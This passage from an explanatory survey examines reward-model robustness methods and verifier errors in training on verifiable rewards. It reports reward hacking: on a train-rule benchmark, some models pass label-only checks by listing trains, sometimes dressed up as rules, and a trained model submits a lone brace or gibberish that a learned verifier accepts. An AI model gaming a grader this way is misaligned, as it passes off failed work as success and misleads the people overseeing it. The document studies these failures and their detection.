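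Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. For the original and edited comparisons, with the better answer first, Crome uses the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ). For each tie it adds

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This term is smallest at Δ = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2 in either direction. (The published formula has an extra minus sign that would reward large differences. This is probably a misprint, since the paper says the term should bring Δ close to zero.) A model that gave every answer the same score would have the lowest possible loss on the ties, but its loss on every other comparison would be 0.69. Crome therefore discourages the extreme over-invariance that the consistency loss of Pinneri and Louizos allowed.

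### A cue that survives the ties

The ties with unrelated questions don't rule out cue-hiding. Suppose that a reward model scores answers by

R = r(q + t),

where r is 1 if the answer is relevant to the question and 0 otherwise, q is its quality, and t is a bonus for containing a table. Under an unrelated question, r is 0 and every pair ties, as the training demands. Under the right question, a table still earns its full bonus. The paper's own explanation allows for this, because it describes the ties as teaching a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant.

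The edited comparisons don't directly remove the bonus either, because when two answers differ only in accuracy, both have a table and the bonus cancels out. But these comparisons can make the bonus less useful by teaching the model to recognise accuracy, which it might otherwise have inferred from the presence of a table.

The researchers also tested another kind of tie that addresses this problem. A language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one in every listed attribute while keeping its own style. The two answers then count as a tie under the original question, so a bonus for style increases the loss.

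### Results on original and altered comparisons

The table gives results for reward models based on Google's Gemma-2-9B language model. "Pairwise" models take two answers together and choose one, while "separate" models score each answer by itself. RRM is an earlier method that builds extra training pairs from answers to other questions, without editing individual attributes. The first column of results comes from held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, and the reWordBench results come from the rebuilt version.

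| Type | Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise | RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise | Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Separate | Standard | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Separate | RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Separate | Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Training on paraphrases had narrowed the accuracy gap between original and altered examples partly by lowering accuracy on the originals, whereas Crome raised accuracy on both. Crome's training also did not include the alterations in reWordBench, so they serve as held-out renamings. The pairwise model did better than both alternatives on 21 of the 23. The small loss on UltraFeedback could be noise, or the model may rely less on cues specific to that data set.

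Crome's advantage over RRM came mainly from safety and reasoning. It beat RRM in both categories in all six combinations of three base models and two reward model types. Attribute edits should also help with the Chat Hard comparisons, where answers differ subtly. Crome beat standard training there in all six cases but lost to RRM in three.

Part of Crome's advantage may come from Gemini's knowledge. RRM's training set is about the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the advantage, but only Crome's edits include a strong language model's judgment of what makes an answer accurate or safe. When the researchers had the weaker Gemma-3-27B write the edits instead, Crome still beat RRM overall, and they suggest that its strength therefore doesn't come only from the writing model's knowledge. But the pairwise model's lead shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2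 points on reWordBench, so that knowledge seems to matter a great deal. A useful control would be to have Gemini write better and worse versions of each answer without first listing attributes.

An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time, compared five versions of Crome. One had no ties, and the others used ties with unrelated questions, paraphrases, the matched rewrites, or a mixture of unrelated questions and matched rewrites. The version without ties did worst, so adding invariance training improved on training sensitivity alone. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench and matched rewrites on reWordBench, which fits the argument about the bonus for tables. All five versions kept the attribute edits, so the ablation doesn't show how well the ties would work alone. RRM is the closest comparison, but it differs from Crome in other ways too.

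The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers to each RewardBench prompt, with GPT-4 as the judge. Excluding ties, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick above RRM's about two thirds of the time, with either 4 or 32 answers to choose from. If Crome had introduced a new cue that was easy to exploit, its advantage would probably have shrunk as the number of answers grew.

The results on harmful prompts are less reassuring. When Crome chose between two answers, the chosen answer complied with the harmful request 32.2% of the time (the attack success rate). When it chose among 32, the rate was 39.4%. With standard training, the rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1%. The increase was smaller with Crome, but choosing among more answers still produced more harmful ones, so Crome apparently still rewards some feature that correlates with compliance.

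### Errors in the list of attributes

Crome relies on a language model to list the qualities that matter. If the list leaves one out, training might teach the reward model to ignore it. Whether this happens depends on how the tied pairs are made.

Matched rewrites carry this risk directly because they only have to match the preferred answer in the listed attributes. If the list omits politeness, for example, a rude answer and a polite one can become a tie. With unrelated questions, no list determines which differences to ignore. No edited comparisons target an unlisted quality, but the original comparisons still reward it. These ties can be wrong for another reason, though. If one answer is a refusal and the other gives instructions for making a weapon, pairing them with a question about pasta makes both irrelevant, but the instructions are still worse. The improvement on safety suggests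 that such cases didn't dominate the training.

The worked example shows how the lists and edits can go wrong. Leaving out essential details is an improvement on the conciseness list but a fault on the completeness list, so the same cut could make an answer better in one comparison and worse in another. To lower clarity, Gemini removed the explanation of how the gases trap heat, although in its own lists that explanation also counts toward accuracy and completeness.

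To make the preferred answer less concise, Gemini added padding that contradicts the original text. The answer first claims that cleared land reflects less sunlight, then that the land causes warming because it reflects the sunlight that trees used to absorb. This changed the answer's accuracy as well as its length, but the check passed it. (The original claim was already doubtful, since cleared land generally reflects more sunlight than forest does.)

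One example can't give an error rate, but the supposedly harmless padding in the study of scientific overclaiming suggests that such mistakes are common.

Gemini was right to include format in its list, because the user had asked for a table. The paper generally treats formatting as irrelevant to quality, so a fixed list of irrelevant features could have wrongly included it here. Making a new list for each question avoids that mistake.

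The researchers acknowledge that the edits may change more than one attribute and can add noise to the training. They rely on the automatic check and the filter to limit this, and they cite the improved results as evidence that the edits are good enough. But the filter could raise the share of wrong labels, because it keeps the pairs on which the earlier reward model disagrees with the label. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the filter removes 60% of the correctly labelled pairs and 5% of the wrongly labelled ones because the earlier model comes within 0.2 of their labels. Then 21% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

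The paper also gives a mathematical argument for the attribute edits. In a simplified model with yes-or-no attributes, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of attributes that matter and grows only slowly with the number that don't. The proof assumes that editing an attribute that matters never changes one that doesn't. Real edits often violate this assumption. For example, adding an explanation also makes an answer longer. The ties are meant to deal with these side effects, which the proof leaves out.

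### Conditions that need no edited text

Length is especially hard to edit, because halving an answer usually removes some of its content. Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that a developer can check on ordinary data instead. Let Z be a feature that should not affect the verdict, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A grader f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

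f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

This is renaming invariance with a tolerance of zero, where Φ contains every version of the text that a different value of Z would have produced. Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check directly whether a model meets the definition. But meeting it has consequences for the scores of whole groups of texts, and those consequences depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

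When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text causes the label. An invariant grader must then satisfy the marginal condition, which requires its score, f(X), to be independent of Z. If Z is length, long and short reviews must have the same distribution of scores.

When a reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes the review, the label causes the text. In this case, the score f(X) must instead be independent of the review's length Z given the label Y. Among five-star reviews, long and short ones must have the same distribution of scores, and the same applies among one-star reviews.

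In most preference data, annotators read the answers and then choose, so the text causes the label and the marginal condition applies. If someone instead writes a good answer and then a deliberately bad one, the label comes first and the conditional version applies. The conditional version can also apply if both Z and the preference affect which comparisons enter the data set.

Choosing the wrong condition can penalise a reward model for scoring answers correctly. Suppose 60 of 100 long answers are good, and 40 of 100 short ones. A perfect reward model, which gives every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0, satisfies the conditional condition. But its scores average 0.6 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, which violates the marginal condition.

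The marginal condition can also be too strict for ordinary preference data. For example, careful writers may produce answers that are both better and longer, even though length itself adds nothing. A perfect model would ignore length but still fail the condition, because its scores would correlate with length. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their conditions assume that the parts of a text that Z doesn't influence are statistically unrelated to Z. If they are related, enforcing the condition discards useful information.

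Satisfying the right condition doesn't guarantee invariance either, because the condition compares groups of texts, while invariance concerns each text individually. For example, a reward model could score long recipes 1 and short recipes 0, but long explanations of code 0 and short ones 1. With equal numbers of all four kinds, long and short answers would have the same distribution of scores, yet changing the length of any answer would reverse its score. Invariance can also fail because the data lack some values of Z, or because an unmeasured cause influences both Z and the text.

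In practice, enforcing the right condition did help. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating it. In one experiment, they attached an artificial marker to common words in product reviews, so that the marker predicted the rating. The conditional penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed with the marker to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best and lowered accuracy. In another experiment where the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore. A conditional penalty that was too strong could also make a classifier give every text the same label, as classifier C did.

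### A penalty on unequal score distributions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied this idea to reward models. They sort answers into M groups, for example by length, and add to the Bradley-Terry loss

λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where the sum covers all pairs of groups and P_m is the distribution of scores in group m. MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are the same. This enforces the marginal condition. Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

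With a larger λ, the reward models ranked shorter answers higher. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports a clearer result with a later method. For mathematical answers, the average score hardly varies between groups of different lengths (standard deviation 0.03). But equal averages are an even weaker requirement than equal distributions, so the hypothetical model with opposite preferences for recipes and code would pass this test too.

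To test flattery, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of comparisons and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then used each reward model to train a language model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. After training with the standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The theory of Veitch and colleagues would predict this order, because the researchers added the phrase according to which answer was already labeled as preferred, so the label helped to cause the text.

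However, the user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but not that it makes the model less likely to agree with false claims. Testing that would require prompts in which the user is wrong.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which all positive reviews mentioned a particular topic. On restaurant reviews that mentioned prices, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. On film reviews it again gave the lowest bias, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 72–76% to 56–61%, where guessing would give 50%. The marginal penalty left more bias but reached 86–89% accuracy. A developer who compared the two penalties only by the bias measure would therefore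 choose the less accurate classifier for film reviews.

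## A verifier that renames the objects in a task

Reward models estimate which answers people would prefer. When a program can check whether an answer is right, developers can use the result of that check as the reward instead. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the program is called the verifier. In mathematics, the verifier compares a language model's final answer with a known solution (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*). For code, it can run tests.

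People write this kind of grader instead of training it, so it can't pick up a cue from training data. But it can still reward wrong answers if it checks less than its author intended. The case below is relevant because the researchers used renaming both to test a model's answers and to help determine its reward.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describe a common form of the training. The model writes several answers to the same task, and the verifier gives each one a reward r_i of 0 or 1. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

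A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r).

If seven of eight answers pass, each of the seven has an advantage of 0.38. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65. A wrongly accepted answer is therefore reinforced most strongly on hard tasks, where few or no answers are correct.

### Finding a rule for trains

In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) built SLR-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to work out a rule from examples. Their program chooses a hidden rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". It then generates random trains and uses the rule to label each one eastbound or westbound. The prompt lists each train's label and the attributes of its cars, such as colour, length and type of wall. The model must write the shortest rule that separates the two groups, in the programming language Prolog. The 20 levels range from two trains and a rule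 with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five.

The verifier runs the model's rule on the trains in the prompt and accepts it if it labels every train correctly. It can't just compare the rule with the hidden one, because the same rule can be written in many ways. It doesn't score the rule's length.

### One answer and two checks

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that such a check also accepts answers that contain no general rule. Suppose train0 carries a red car and is eastbound, while train1 carries a blue car and is westbound. The general rule "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car" and the statement "train0 is eastbound" both give the right labels.

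Their method for catching this, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, checks the same answer twice. Let B be the facts about the trains, E⁺ the eastbound trains, E⁻ the westbound ones, and H the model's answer. The ordinary check, which they call extensional verification, accepts H if B and H together imply that every train in E⁺ is eastbound and don't imply this for any train in E⁻.

The renaming check, or isomorphic verification, gives every train and car a new name but keeps the names of attributes such as "red". The check then applies the same condition to π(B), π(E⁺) and π(E⁻), where π is the renaming, and leaves H exactly as the model wrote it. An answer is a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails the renaming check.

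In the example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels. "Train0 is eastbound" fails because no train has that name anymore, and t1 is left without a label. The check also rejects a list written as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it contains car0", because the cars have new names too.

The model must not answer again after the renaming. If it received the renamed task in a new prompt, it could write a new list with the new names. *ALBI* (2026) describes a test in which the system does answer the renamed task. The test renames predicates (the words for attributes and relations) and checks whether the system can still find a correct rule. This can show whether the system depends on familiar words, but not whether a particular answer is a list.

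The renaming check never rejects a correct rule that contains no names. If H names no specific train or car, every logical step from the facts to a label still holds after the renaming, so H either passes both checks or fails both. The exception is a rule that compares names as text, for example alphabetically. As with renamed variables in code, nobody has to judge whether the renaming changed the correct verdict.

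### Which models wrote lists

Helff and colleagues tested 16 models and settings on 1,000 tasks each. The eight that they classify as trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, they count 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. (Their detailed results give 83 for GPT-5-mini at high effort, and 41 and 459 for the two halves of the benchmark.)

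One small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote 368 of these 500 shortcuts. The table shows results for the five hardest levels, which contain 250 tasks. The last column, the sum of the first two, is the share of answers that would pass the ordinary check.

| Model | Passed both checks | Shortcuts | Passed the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% |
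| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The ordinary check alone would rank GPT-5-nano first and GPT-5 third on the hardest tasks, even though GPT-5-nano found a real rule in only 3% of them.

The benchmark may never have ranked the models this way. The 2025 paper on SLR-Bench gives GPT-5-nano a score of only 2% on the hardest tasks. Both papers report that its run cost $2.81, so they probably graded the same answers. If so, the earlier verifier already rejected most of the lists, and the ordinary check in the 2026 paper is weaker than the one used for the published scores. The ordinary check still shows what a verifier that checks only the labels would reward.

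Helff and colleagues conclude that models resort to shortcuts more often as tasks become harder. Part of the increase occurs because models fail more often on hard tasks, and a list is only useful to a model that hasn't found the rule. GPT-5-nano failed to find a rule in about 65 of the 250 tasks in levels 6 to 10 and wrote a list in 37 of those failures, or 57%. In the hardest five levels, it failed in about 242 tasks and wrote a list in 184 of them, or 76%. The number of lists rose fivefold, but the share of failures that ended in a list rose by only a third.

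They also conclude that more computation during reasoning leads to more shortcuts. GPT-5-mini's results strongly support this, because at higher effort it took more shortcuts even though it left fewer tasks unsolved. But other models don't follow the pattern. On AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a page from the same research group, GPT-5-nano has 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. The open model GPT-OSS 120B has 4, 57 and 11.

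The link to verifiable rewards is also less clear than the first results suggest. Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, whose training is public and did use verifiable rewards, wrote no lists. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of this training, wrote 13. The leaderboard shows no shortcuts for 30 of its 56 models and settings, including Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 81% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 Mini. The group's toolkit page, AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, says more cautiously that "some LLMs" abandon the search for a rule.

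Some answers presented the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it contains car0_1 or car1_1", continuing until the rule covered every eastbound train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for concealing the shortcut. But the prompt requires the answer to be a rule, so the models may only have been following the format. A test without this requirement could help separate the two explanations.

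### Renaming as part of the reward

To test whether the verifier can cause the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on SLR-Bench. They rewarded one using the ordinary check and the other using the renaming check, and kept everything else the same. Each run lasted about 500 steps. Throughout both runs, they measured the reward under each check, out of a maximum of 10.

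With the ordinary check as the reward, the ordinary and renaming rewards rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary reward kept rising while the renaming reward levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

This is much better evidence of a cause than the comparison between finished models, because only the verifier differed. But there was only one run with each verifier, so the point at which the gap opened could vary. A gap near zero also doesn't show that the second model learned to find rules, since a model that never passed either check would have no gap. The renaming reward at the end of each run is a better measure of whether the model learned to find them.

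This use of renaming leaves the grader fixed and requires each answer to be invariant to it, whereas a consistency loss changes the grader. The answer must still label every renamed train correctly, so renaming doesn't replace the correctness test. An empty answer would be unaffected by renaming but would fail that test.

Helff and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from one family of tasks, sorting trains with logical rules, and that they used a fairly small model in the training experiment. They leave open whether the results extend to mathematical or causal reasoning. A modest next step would be to test on SLR-Homes, a set of 500 house-classification tasks that the 2025 paper already provides.

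### A list without names

The renaming check changes only the names of objects, so a model can still list the examples by their attributes. Invariance has this limit in general, because a model can still use any cue that the renamings leave unchanged.

Suppose the hidden rule is that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car, and the prompt contains four trains with two cars each:

| Train | First car | Second car | Label |
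|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | short, red | long, blue | eastbound |
| train1 | long, red | short, green | eastbound |
| train2 | short, blue | long, green | westbound |
| train3 | short, yellow | long, white | westbound |

A model could answer, "A train is eastbound if it has a short red car and a long blue car, or a long red car and a short green car." This rule describes train0 and train1 without naming them. It labels all four trains correctly, even after they are renamed t1 to t4. By the formal criterion it isn't a shortcut, although it lists the eastbound trains just as "train0 and train1 are eastbound" does.

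Choosing different new names would not help, because an answer without names always gets the same result from both checks. This answer uses combinations of attributes as proxies in place of names, so a verifier that accepts it has only hidden the cue. Renaming the colours as well would not help either, because the correct rule needs the word "red" and would fail too.

Testing the model's answer on new trains would show whether it only lists the trains it was given. SLR-Bench stores the hidden rule for each task, so the verifier could generate new trains, label them with that rule and run the answer on them. A new train with a short red car and a long white one is eastbound under the rule, but the answer would get it wrong because the list doesn't include it.

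| Answer | Original names | New names | Fresh trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a red car | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Is train0 or train1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Has one of the two combinations | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A few fresh trains would be enough to catch the list in this example. With five colours and two lengths, there are ten kinds of car and 100 ordered pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, 36 contain a red car, but only four of those match one of the two combinations. The list therefore matches one in nine eastbound trains, and the chance that it matches five fresh ones in a row is about 1 in 59,000. A rule that mislabels only 1% of trains is harder to catch, because it passes a test with 50 fresh trains 61% of the time.

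The fresh-train check can also reject a sensible answer. If the only eastbound train in the prompt has a short red car and the only westbound one has a long blue car, "carries a short car" fits as well as "carries a red car". The prompt doesn't show which rule the program used. The check is therefore fairest on tasks with enough examples to rule out the alternatives.

Another option is to limit the length of the rule, which the model is already instructed to keep short. The list above uses eight attribute conditions, and the true rule uses one. In the 2025 paper, about a fifth of all answers had at least eight conditions, and 14% of those passed. Some of the answers that passed may have been lists of attributes, but others may have been long-winded versions of the right rule, which a strict limit would unfairly reject.

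### Verifiers that learn

Written verifiers in mathematics have the opposite weakness and often reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used programs. More than 99% of the answers each program accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A program may, for example, fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

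Developers can reduce this problem by sending rejected answers to a learned verifier. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to do this. On a fixed set of answers that a program had rejected, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of the answers it accepted that were correct rose from 68% to 73%.

A model trained with this verifier as part of its reward learned to submit a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier often marked correct. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell. This collapse did not occur with an untrained version of the verifier, although that version was less accurate on the fixed set.

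Isomorphic Perturbation Testing would not have caught these answers. It works on the trains because an answer that lists objects has to name them. An opening brace contains no names, so renaming the people or variables in a mathematics problem doesn't change the answer. A verifier that accepts it before the renaming will probably accept it afterwards.

The method's practice of measuring the reward against a second, stricter grader during training does carry over. Helff and colleagues used the renaming check for this, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators in a separate check. But a learned second grader is less secure than a logical guarantee, because the model might learn to fool both graders.

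Rephrasing a finished answer comes closer to the renaming check. Gupta and Joshi studied a process reward model, a learned grader that scores each step of a solution. After another model had trained against it, rephrasing that model's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward. Much of the gain had therefore depended on wording. The other 57% could still come from cues that survive rephrasing, and some of the loss could be justified if the rephrasing damaged the reasoning. Renaming the trains avoids the second problem because the facts stay logically the same.

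The type of learned verifier also matters. Huang and colleagues tried to fool several with empty symbols, misleading opening phrases and other tricks. Their own verifier, which writes out its reasoning before it decides, accepted wrong answers with misleading openings 35% of the time, up from 21.7% before its training. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1% of wrong answers under each of six main kinds of attack. When it supplied the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a direct verdict makes a verifier ignore irrelevant text. They did not isolate this cause, but a version of xVerify with only 0.5 billion parameters was just as hard to fool, so size doesn't seem to explain the resistance.

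### Testing a verifier before training

A developer can look for such errors before any model trains on the reward. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generates answers whose correctness is known and gives them to two verifiers, one loose and one strict. An answer that only the loose verifier accepts might be one that a model could learn to exploit. Similarly, an answer on the trains counts as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check, which acts as the loose verifier, but fails the renaming check, which acts as the strict one.

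Ray deliberately put common mistakes into the loose verifiers. One of them accepted an answer if the first number in it was correct, whatever the final answer was. The loose verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of the wrong instructions to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none of them. New rewrites that kept the same kinds of error still produced many disagreements, so the problem wasn't limited to a few exact phrases. When a simple search received only the reward from the loose mathematics verifier, it found an exploitable answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials.

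Ray also tested existing programs. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that he counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the correct value but didn't mark it clearly as the final answer, so a more lenient grader might reasonably accept them. Another program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong instructions, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many answers a verifier can process.

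These tests take little compute, and Ray ran them on an ordinary computer. Someone could have given the ordinary train verifier a few handwritten lists of names and found its flaw in minutes, without the two days on 64 processors that the training experiment took. But comparing that verifier with the renaming verifier would not have revealed the problem with the list of attributes, because both accept it. To catch it, a tester would have to include such a list and label it wrong in advance, or add fresh trains to the strict verifier.

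Ray's errors were artificial, and he didn't train a language model against any of the verifiers. A model in training may also find answers that no tester thought of. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that a verifier's errors change as the model improves, so accuracy measured beforehand is weak evidence of robustness during training. They recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. In the train task, a developer could run the fresh-train check on a sample of accepted answers at regular intervals and inspect any that fail.
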